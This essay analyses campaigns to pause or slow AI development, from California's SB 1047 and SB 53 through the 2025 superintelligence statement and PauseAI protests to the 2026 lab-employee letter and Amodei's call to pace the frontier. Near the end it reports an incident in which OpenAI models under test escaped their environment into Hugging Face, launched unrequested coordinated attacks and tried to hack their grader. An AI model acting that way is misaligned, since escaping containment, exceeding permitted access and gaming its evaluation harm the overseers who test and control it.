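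Suppose legislators introduce 100 bills. Twenty are strong, each with a 50 per cent chance of passing every time it is introduced, and 80 are weak, each with a 5 per cent chance. About 14 pass. Sponsors then reintroduce all ten strong bills that failed, but only a quarter of the 76 weak ones. About 6 of these 29 bills pass. That is 21 per cent, compared with 14 per cent the first time, even though no bill's chances have changed.

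Repeated ballot measures avoid some of this problem, since voters answer nearly the same question twice, but other things change between votes. In 2010, 46.5 per cent of California voters supported legalising recreational cannabis, and the measure failed. In 2016, 57 per cent supported a similar measure, and it passed. The first campaign may have helped, but by then Californians could also see how legalisation was working in Colorado and Washington, where voters had approved it in 2012.

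SB 53 has the same difficulty, and it also differs from a second request for a pause. Wiener could remove provisions until the governor would sign and still have a useful law, but a pause would no longer be a pause if it didn't stop anything. California could also act alone, whereas a company or country asked to stop training usually wants its rivals to stop too.

### What lawmakers gave up, and what came back

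For a year or so, the record in California supported the view that a pause is out of reach. The requirements that could have stopped a company from releasing a model disappeared. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. Late amendments also narrowed the bill's protection for whistleblowers (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). SB 1047 would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers, but the new protections in SB 53 cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents.

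New York's experience suggests that California's weaker law, SB 53, became more of an obstacle than the veto. The veto did not deter Gounardes from proposing a release ban or his colleagues from passing it. But once California had enacted SB 53, Hochul could offer its text as an alternative. By October 2026 Illinois had a law too, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Supporters of a failed bill may therefore help produce a compromise that later governors treat as the most they need to accept.

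The industry's opposition also continued after the veto. CalChamber and TechNet opposed SB 53 too. In August 2025, investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political spending network called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly, who was running for Congress.

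Some federal politicians tried to stop states from regulating AI. The US Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. That December, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge such laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act anyway. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that both states' laws could be prime targets.

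This is evidence of strong opposition, but weak evidence that SB 1047's failure caused it. The federal campaign targeted state AI laws in general. Leading the Future singled out Bores after his bill passed the legislature, so its spending was a response to advocates' success. Opponents would have had reasons to fight the later laws even if they had never heard of SB 1047.

SB 53's narrow scope became a political issue in 2026. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener called this a mistake. Under SB 53, developers must report losing control of a model only if someone is hurt or killed. SB 1047 would have covered a model acting without a user's request whenever this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so it might have applied to a hack that injured nobody.

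On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers introduced bills that went well beyond SB 1047. Mowshowitz (2026) describes three of them in *RTFB*. AB 1 would strengthen SB 53. SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, would limit the share of computing power that companies can use for AI research and could cap how fast AI capabilities advance. SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, joined Becker to present SB 27. The next day, PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported that lawmakers also wanted independent auditors stationed inside the leading companies. SB 53 had left out a weaker version of this requirement.

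Introducing a bill is easy and none of these has passed, but they contradict the prediction that the veto would put stronger measures out of reach for long. Mowshowitz thinks SB 27 would have been far outside the Overton window a year earlier, and credits events rather than earlier campaigns for the change. That seems right for the limits on computing power and the moratorium, which were never part of SB 1047. AB 1 owes more to the vetoed bill, because it amends an existing law.

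## The 2025 superintelligence statement and the protests around it

In October 2025, two and a half years after AI companies ignored its request for a six-month pause, the Future of Life Institute asked for a halt with no end date. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

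### A longer halt with a narrower target

Signatories disagreed about how much they were asking for. One of them wrote in Asia Times that the statement was an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the 2023 call for a temporary pause. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed both texts, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a request for adequate safety measures, as quoted in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026).

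| | March 2023 letter | October 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| What should stop | Training any system more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence |
| Start | Immediately | No date |
| End | After at least six months | When scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it |
| Who should act | All AI laboratories, or governments if they fail to | Not specified |

The ban demanded in 2025 would last longer but cover less. A developer who thinks superintelligence is decades away could sign the statement and still train the next model, while one who expects it within two years would have to stop soon.

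The statement's lack of a deadline also makes its failure harder to identify. As Jaan Tallinn argued in 2023, a refusal to halt indefinitely is less informative than a refusal to halt for six months. So if companies ignore the statement, that is weaker evidence that a pause is out of reach than their refusal in 2023 was.

### Why the organisers asked again

The organisers told TIME that they started a new campaign because superintelligence might be only one or two years away. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, thought the companies would probably stop only if people at every level of society realised they did not want superintelligence. He added that "the beliefs are already there", but people did not feel free to state them.

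This is Kuran's argument about hidden opinion almost word for word. The organisers also wrote above the statement that they wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures opposed a rush to superintelligence. This aim was on the page that people signed, so it can't have been an excuse invented afterwards. In 2023, Tegmark gave his clearest account of a similar aim only after the pause had failed to happen.

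The organisers kept the statement short to attract a varied group of signatories. They left out the 2023 letter's proposals for audits, liability rules and computing limits. This gave critics less to attack, but it also left nothing a legislator could copy into a bill.

The policy analyst Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, pressed this point in a debate with Tegmark on The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. He argued that a ban needs a legal definition, and that any workable definition would also cover systems people would want, such as one that solves most open problems in mathematics but threatens no one. He also thought that researchers would have to build large parts of a superintelligence to learn whether it was safe. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do that, and it might become a dangerous monopoly.

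Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. Regulators could list the harms society would not accept, and companies would have to show independent experts that a system would not cause them, as drug makers do. Ball answered, correctly, that this was a licensing system and no longer a ban. Tegmark's proposal was also close to what the institute had asked governments for in September 2023, when the six-month pause it had called for would have ended. The policy behind the institute's public demand had changed much less in two years than the demand itself.

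The blogger Scott Alexander defended the statement's vagueness because he thought people could first establish that many of them cared and then work out specific plans. Researchers have since done some of that work by describing how a prohibition could operate in practice, and they cite the statement in their introduction. By Kingdon's standard, that work makes the statement more useful.

### The poll and the reaction

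The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults from 29 September to 5 October, shortly before the statement's launch. Its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI now. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits that group into 30 per cent who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34 per cent who would accept it once it was safe and controllable. Another 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible. On AI in general, 73 per cent wanted slow, heavily regulated development and 12 per cent opposed strong regulation.

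Tegmark summarised this as 95 per cent of Americans not wanting a race to superintelligence. That figure includes the 31 per cent who chose neither a halt nor maximum speed, some of whom may have had no opinion. The institute also wrote the questions and briefly explained the terms to respondents first.

Two polls do not show that opposition had grown since the first letter. In the 2023 survey by Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 71 per cent supported public campaigns to slow AI. In 2025, 64 per cent wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe. The questions differ too much for the figures to be compared, so these polls are not evidence that the campaign moved public opinion.

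Support for a pause may also depend on which other policies are offered. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between policies for advanced AI. They preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative. Many people who tell pollsters they want a pause may mainly want someone to be in control of AI.

Companies did not change course. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* noted that the 2023 letter had not affected the industry's pace. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the 2025 statement a "Stop AI" letter, although its organisers praised AI tools for medicine and science.

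The response hardest to reconcile with the groundwork view came from a sympathiser, Zvi Mowshowitz. He had welcomed the 2023 letter without signing it, but wrote in October 2025 that he had been wrong. He thought the letter had weakened the statement on extinction that followed two months later, and that opponents had used it for years to "browbeat or mock" anyone who worried about advanced AI, as if all of them had wanted that pause. He still supported the new statement. This is one person's impression, and he offered no count of such attacks. But his account is more credible than the same complaint from an opponent, because he was admitting a mistake about a campaign he had favoured.

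### Who came back and who was new

More than 700 people had signed the statement when TIME reported its launch. The total had nearly reached 65,000 by the Future of Life Institute's next monthly newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. In July 2026 the statement's page showed 71,390, including 5,000 people who had signed the same text through the campaign group Ekō. So about nine in ten of those signatures came at the start, as in 2023. The institute's general page of open letters has shown 134,015, without explaining the difference. Either total is more than twice the 31,810 on the 2023 letter.

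Signature totals do not show whether the same people stayed involved. One way to check is to look for the people the institute and TIME singled out in 2025 among the first 230 or so names in the *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023).

| Group | Named in 2025 | Also on the early 2023 list |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers and AI company leaders | 7 | 3 (Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Emad Mostaque) |
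| Nobel laureates outside AI | 4 | 0 |
| Other business figures | 3 | 1 (Steve Wozniak) |
| Politicians and security officials | 5 | 0 |
| Conservative media figures | 2 | 0 |
| Religious leaders and advisers | 3 | 0 |
| Writers, performers and royalty | 9 | 1 (Yuval Noah Harari) |
| Total | 33 | 5 |

Five of the six signatories whom newspapers featured most in March 2023 signed again: Bengio, Russell, Harari, Wozniak and Mostaque. Elon Musk did not. Only five of the 33 names recur, but a publicist naturally puts new and surprising names first, so the low share of familiar ones is better evidence of recruitment than of people leaving the first coalition.

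The best-known newcomer from the field was Geoffrey Hinton, who in 2023 had signed only the extinction statement. A few people at the leading companies also signed, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, and the institute reported others from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In 2023, The Decoder had found three DeepMind researchers and a Google developer among the pause letter's early signatories, but nobody from OpenAI. Peng Zhang, who runs the Chinese AI company Zhipu, signed the 2025 statement too. His signature matters more than most celebrities' if a prohibition needs both the United States and China.

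The larger change was among signatories from outside the field. The early 2023 signatories were overwhelmingly professors and technologists, with a few politicians such as the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang. They included no clergy and nobody like Steve Bannon, the Trump ally who hosts *War Room*. In 2025, Bannon signed the same statement as Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Tegmark told Fortune (2025) that the argument used to be "the nerds versus the nerds" and that criticism had now gone mainstream.

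The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, and wrote that the text built on the letters of 2023. That directly acknowledges the earlier calls, though the center has a stake in them. It is possible that none of the new signatories joined because of those calls. Hundreds of millions of people had started using chatbots in the meantime, and a bishop or an actor could have become worried by using one.

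### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The institute then tried to turn a list of individuals into an alliance of organisations. In early January 2026, about 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that none of them knew who else was coming until they entered the room. Tegmark had invited them personally after months of conversations. They included church leaders, trade unionists, people who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president, and supporters of Donald Trump. Every position they considered won at least 94 per cent approval.

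They issued *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* on 4 March. In *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute lists the declaration's 33 principles under five headings, such as keeping humans in charge and avoiding concentrated power. The principles call for labels that tell people when they are talking to a bot, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives in some egregious cases. AI Productivity reports that the endorsers also want mandatory shutdown mechanisms and a scientific consensus on safety before development goes ahead. The consensus condition repeats part of the October demand.

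The organisers chose not to invite anyone from the industry. In 2017 the same institute had gathered AI leaders at Asilomar in California to agree on 23 principles, which Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk endorsed. Emilia Javorsky, who directs one of its programmes, said company interests tend to dominate whenever they are present. The institute was therefore looking for people who could get politicians to force developers to hold back, rather than mainly trying to persuade the developers themselves, as it had in March 2023.

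*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists 42 endorsing organisations. Roughly a third already worked on AI policy or AI risk. Several of the others had worked on AI only where it affected their own members, and one that looks new to the issue had joined an earlier fight.

| Organisation | Earlier work on AI | Earlier calls to restrain advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| American Federation of Teachers | Guidelines for AI in schools | None known |
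| AFL-CIO Tech Institute | Jobs and workers' rights | None known |
| Progressive Democrats of America | None known | None known |
| Institute for Family Studies | Technology's effects on families | None known |
| Congress of Christian Leaders | None known | Its leader, Johnnie Moore, signed the October 2025 statement |
| SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union | Consent and pay for digital copies of performers | Supported SB 1047 in 2024 |
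| Economic Security Project | AI legislation | Its Californian arm sponsored SB 1047 |
| PauseAI | Campaigning for a pause | Yes, since 2023 |

Randi Weingarten, the teachers' union president, said her union and the institute had been on "parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it". She was describing two groups with separate worries finding each other, and she gave no credit there to the 2023 letter. The actors' union came to AI through its members' contracts. In 2023 it won terms requiring studios to get an actor's consent and pay the actor before using AI to copy them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails*. The AFL-CIO still presents its AI programme as a matter of good union jobs and human dignity.

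So the failed calls probably helped less directly, by leaving an organisation with staff, money and a recognised name. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* still introduced the institute to readers in 2026 through its pause letter. In the weeks around the declaration, the institute also began an advertising campaign in five states with a budget of up to $8 million. A group that had never called for a pause could in principle have run the same campaign with that budget, but it would first have had to make itself known.

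Whether the new allies would back a pause is uncertain, since an organisation can endorse all 33 principles because it cares about a few of them. The institute also supports its allies' causes. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) records that in May 2026 the institute added its name to a letter about workers' rights that unions and their allies had sent to Congress. Anton Leicht predicted that politicians would take up the movement's popular worry about jobs and drop catastrophic risk, and an alliance in which most members care about jobs could make that easier. It could also give people worried about catastrophe a hearing with politicians who had ignored them. Weingarten's reasoning favours the second possibility. She said legislators could ignore a teachers' union alone, but would be nervous if other unions, churches and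 some of their political opponents joined it.

### PauseAI, the hunger strikes and the marches

Street protest has stayed small by comparison. The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in 2023, and it campaigns for an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful systems. In June 2025 about 60 supporters staged a mock trial of Google DeepMind outside its London office. They accused the company of breaking an international promise by releasing a model without publishing its safety tests on time. Two months later 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from the group making the same complaint. That was a good result for so few people, though the parliamentarians were asking the company to keep its promise and had not endorsed a pause.

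In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet soon began another outside DeepMind in London. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop racing to build more powerful AI. The London strikers asked only that Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, say his company would pause if the others did. The strikes lasted from about a week to about a month, and ended without either company meeting the demands.

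In 2026, marchers took the London strikers' question to other companies. One march that spring received national press coverage. Organisers then expected about 110 people to march on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 11 July. They wanted Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if others also paused. Six organisations had joined by then, including the National Union of Healthcare Workers, though most focused on AI safety.

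One organiser claims that these actions have already worked. After the earlier march, Anthropic wrote that it expected it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other laboratories verifiably did the same. OpenAI wrote that coordination, including slowing frontier development, would become more important. The organiser believes the march was instrumental in OpenAI's case, but says the reasons must stay private for now. The organiser also credits the hunger strike with leading the journalist Emily Chang to ask Hassabis, months later, whether he would support a pause if everyone else paused. Hassabis said he thought he would.

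The marchers asked for a conditional commitment, and two companies soon published something close to one. Outsiders can check the order of these events and the wording of the replies, but not the private evidence, and the organiser's only evidence about Anthropic is the order of events. Both companies also had their own reasons to publish. They were writing about AI that speeds up AI research, a subject that worried their own staff enough to produce an employees' letter that July. Suppose an observer starts with a 20 per cent estimate that the march mattered, and thinks the statements had an 80 per cent chance of appearing if it did and a 60 per cent chance if it did not. Seeing the statements appear should raise that estimate only to 25 per cent.

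The claim about Hassabis is weaker. Chang's question closely matches the strikers' demand, but a reporter could have thought of it without the hunger strike. Interviewers had already asked Google's chief executive about a pause in 2023, and once executives say they cannot stop alone, the obvious next question is whether they would stop if everyone did. Chang or her producers could settle the matter by saying where the question came from.

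The replies still have some value, whoever prompted them. Three companies have now told one another in public that they might each stop if their rivals did. But they did not explain how any company could be sure that the rest had stopped, and a chief executive loses little by agreeing to stop on a condition that looks unlikely to be met.

### What research on protest predicts

Campaigners often say that a radical wing makes the rest of a movement look reasonable. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this radical flank effect in 2022 with two online experiments on 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. All participants read the same description of a moderate group, but the description of another faction in the same movement varied in whether it had radical aims and whether it used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Radical tactics,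 but not radical aims alone, made people see the moderate group as less radical, identify with it more and support it more.

That result counts against the hope that demanding a ban will make licensing look mild, because a ban is a radical aim. It fits Joseph Overton's original account, which gave no such role to bold demands. A lawful march is not a radical tactic in the experiments' sense either, and a hunger strike harms only the striker, so neither is likely to produce much of the effect. The experiments measured opinions minutes after people had read a short text, but a study of real protests in Britain found something similar over a longer period. After Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022, support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from about 50 to about 53 per cent in a survey of 1,415 people. Pause advocates might hope for a change of that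 size, but only if their moderates are well known enough for people to turn to.

Researchers have also studied whether the size of a protest matters. This is hard to measure because big crowds gather where a cause is already popular. The economists Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag, Stan Veuger and David Yanagizawa-Drott therefore used the weather on 15 April 2009, when the conservative Tea Party movement held rallies across the United States. Rain kept people at home in some places, and it was unrelated to local politics once the researchers allowed for how likely rain was in each place. They could therefore isolate the effect of a larger crowd by comparing wet places with dry ones. They estimated that each additional protester produced between seven and fourteen extra Republican votes in the 2010 congressional elections. Places with bigger rallies also had more local organising afterwards.

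The Tea Party rallies were close to a failed call, since they did not stop the government spending they opposed and Congress passed its health care law a year later. They still changed the next election, which is good evidence that a protest can fail to win its demand and still help later efforts. But several hundred thousand people took part, in hundreds of places, and one party was eager to adopt their cause. At the same ratio of 7 to 14 votes per protester, the 110 marchers in San Francisco would be worth between 770 and 1,540 votes. The lesson for pause advocates would be to hold many more and larger local events, and to worry less about which company's offices they march to.

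Neither line of research covers how campaigners themselves react to losing. The psychologist Winnifred Louis and colleagues describe four possible reactions in their DIME model.

- Disidentification: people stop thinking of themselves as part of the movement and leave.
- Innovation: they try new tactics.
- Moralisation: they come to see the issue more as one of right and wrong.
- Energisation: they try harder.

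The group tested part of this on Australia's 2017 postal vote on same-sex marriage, surveying people before and after the result. The 420 supporters, who won, became more alike, while the 419 opponents split into four groups: those who accepted defeat and withdrew, those who stayed moderately involved, those who carried on as before and those who looked for new methods. The last group was generally the most willing to act and the most ready to justify radical action. People's anger, commitment and confidence before the vote helped predict which group they ended up in.

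People who wanted a pause in 2023 showed all four reactions. Musk left to build AI. Others started fasting outside offices or recruited bishops. The language became more moral, with talk of a "pro-human" movement replacing talk of shared safety protocols, and the institute spent more than before. Such examples are easy to find because hardly any behaviour after a defeat would contradict the model, which is a weakness. Its useful prediction is that a failed call divides a movement, as a few people become much more committed while the average supporter may be no more committed than before. Unlike a referendum, a refused letter does not settle the matter, so fewer of the losers have a reason to accept defeat.

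### Do alarm and protest polarise?

A minority that becomes more radical can do disproportionate damage. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from a man who had belonged to Stop AI, a group known for blocking the company's doors. The group said he was no longer a member and that it remained committed to non-violence. Nick Bostrom lists extremism and polarisation among the ways a campaign for a pause could backfire, and some experimental evidence supports this concern. In 2020 Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in six experiments that people supported a movement less when its protests were more disruptive or harmful. This is compatible with the radical flank result, because an action can reduce support for the group that takes it and still help a more moderate group.

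Some critics make the same complaint about alarm in general, arguing that talk of extinction forces people to choose sides and that officials who might have accepted modest rules will then oppose everything the alarmed side wants. Mowshowitz replies that heeding this complaint gives a veto to anyone willing to threaten hostility. If powerful people say they will politicise a danger whenever others mention it, the others gain little by keeping quiet, because the danger remains and nobody knows how many people see it.

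There is better evidence on whether the public has polarised along party lines, and so far it mostly has not. The institute tested the declaration's principles on a sample split evenly between the parties, and Nguyen reports that even the least popular had 69 per cent support. In another poll from around the October statement, nearly 70 per cent of voters, and 70 per cent of Republicans, said oversight of AI companies was extremely or very important. These questions are easy to agree with, though, and a specific bill identified with one party might divide people quickly.

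Transformer, whose publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute, noted that the director of the White House science office had recently dismissed existential risk from AI. David Sacks, then the president's chief adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" in the week before the superintelligence statement appeared. Anthropic had never agreed to pause and had not signed the 2023 letter, so campaigners would probably have faced similar attacks even if they had been quieter.

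## The calls from inside AI companies in 2026

Most of the people who asked for a pause in 2023 worked outside the leading AI companies. On 28 July 2026, employees of those companies published their own request, *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 people have signed. The employees wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve too quickly for anyone to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

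The AI company employees who signed the open letter wanted the ability to slow down later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They thought that society might need to buy time, but that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing alone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, wanted the world to develop the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination" even if nobody ever had to use it. The employees' letter, like the 2025 superintelligence statement, set no deadline, so there is no specific date on which it failed.

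They also avoided the word "pause", which Anthropic had used weeks before. Quartz (2026) reports that in June Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, called for a way for developers and governments to slow or temporarily pause frontier development together. Mowshowitz thought "pace" was a very strong choice, because people could sign without deciding that the danger already warranted action. Not all press coverage kept this distinction. The day after the letter appeared, CBS News reported on its signatories under the headline *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*.

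### Who signed, and what their names show

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. On the first evening, Andrew Trask, quoted by Mowshowitz, compared the names with staff numbers on LinkedIn. By that count, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The combined share was about 4 per cent, and it would be only about 5 per cent even if all 1,386 signatories worked at those three companies. But the staff totals include many people who do no research, and senior researchers signed at a much higher rate.

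Mowshowitz took the signatures as strong evidence that support for avoiding catastrophe was greater than people had thought. Kuran's theory of hidden opinion would predict this, but some signatories seem to have changed their minds rather than revealed an old belief. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that the recent pace had shocked him even after three years of testing what AI can do. Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wished they were harder. Signing was also fairly safe, at least at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed too. The letter therefore shows how many people would speak once their employers approved, but not how many had been hiding the same view in 2023.

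The signatories' reasons differed widely. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who posts as viemccoy also signed but promised accelerationist followers to fight any permanent pause. Dean Ball had argued against a ban on superintelligence in 2025 and had since joined OpenAI. He did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but he thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

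Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of AI catastrophe, thought the signatories had achieved this breadth by being too soft. He called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024". In his view, the phrase "emerging risks" let readers think of AI models hacking a company when the signatories meant the possible end of humanity. He also called "pace" a weasel word. He wanted the signatories to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred that sentence, but thought many people would not have signed a statement with the word "stop" in it.

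The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published revised probabilities for how humanity might handle advanced AI. He had become substantially more optimistic that people would choose wisely. Such before-and-after forecasts are rare, but Kokotajlo called his numbers guesses and said the revision also reflected other evidence from the previous two months. His reaction to the call was based on how many people signed and how senior they were, not on any decision by the government they had addressed.

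Two readers of Mowshowitz's post disagreed about whether that government would listen. One argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return as chief executive, and compared this letter to physicists' unsuccessful appeals against nuclear weapons. The other, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said officials know they are not experts, so credible public statements help them justify a wider range of actions.

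### Amodei's call to slow down

The request became more urgent six weeks later, in the second week of September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that two senior colleagues publicly backed much of what Coxon wrote. One was Evan Hubinger, who in 2023 had called responsible scaling policies "pauses done right". He now put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

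On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for companies to improve AI more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was an incident that July, in which OpenAI models being tested broke out of their closed environment and got into Hugging Face, a website where developers store and share code. Many AI agents had worked together on attacks that nobody had asked for, and had tried to hack the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

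He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order.

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI improves without checks.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

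Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). For the third step, Amodei thought a ban on narrow uses such as making biological weapons would be easiest to agree on, followed by testing before release and then a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with a deterrent.

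Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting. He hoped it would give researchers an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability. The slowdown needed to gain that time depends on how close those levels are. If AI would otherwise reach them in T months, cutting the rate of progress to a fraction k of what it was would gain T(1/k − 1) months. With 12 months left, companies would have to halve the rate to gain one year. With only 6 months left, they would have to cut it to a fifth to gain two years.

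### The reactions

Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to bring in outside evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed, and Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

Musk was one of the most famous signatories of the March 2023 letter, although Axios wrongly reported that he had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown. He did not join the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and Mowshowitz noted that Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing from the July letter. Musk had founded that company within months of signing the 2023 letter, so his three approving words in 2026 were weak evidence of what he would do.

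David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, accused the companies of regulatory capture, or getting rules written to suit the industry they are supposed to control. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that he told them to go ahead and slow down without asking for anything in return. He preferred to discipline them through product liability law, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said the concern was "becoming a panic".

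Part of Sacks's challenge was fair. Anthropic could have slowed its own work without anyone's permission, but it promised to let evaluators in, not to slow down alone. A joint slowdown, however, may break antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei said some useful forms of coordination would need government support for this reason. Altman thought companies could begin improving safety without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption.

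President Trump was more hostile. On 13 September he complained about "very negative forces" raising fears of things that would not happen, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. He wanted to preserve the American lead over China. The next day he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. That day he also said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Grech (2026) in *Dario Is Right*.

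Two weeks later, however, Trump brought the companies to the White House. On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". It provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formal self-regulation with only a vague reference to future laws. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as largely settled. Amodei had asked for outside evaluators 17 days earlier, so the accord included the request that was least likely to slow development.

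### What had changed by 6 December

| Request | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic (Amodei) | Met. They have begun work |
| Outside evaluators at the other leading companies (Amodei) | Partly met. Altman promised them, and the White House accord includes them but is voluntary |
| Common standards and limits on pace among companies in democracies (Amodei) | Not met. OpenAI and Anthropic have made proposals |
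| US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing (July signatories) | Not met |
| Coordination with China (Amodei) | Not met, apart from steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents |
| Slower improvement in AI (Amodei, Altman, Musk, Hassabis) | Not met. Improvement sped up |

On 20 November METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. METR also calculated from OpenAI's data that its base models' text prediction had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous three years. In October Google DeepMind had reported no significant acceleration in its own progress, which does not mean that its progress had slowed.

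OpenAI came closest to a pause. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which models learn from rewards. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited internet access. According to Nolan, employees' concerns were part of the reason OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training that summer. But she reports that OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, two weeks before Altman endorsed pacing.

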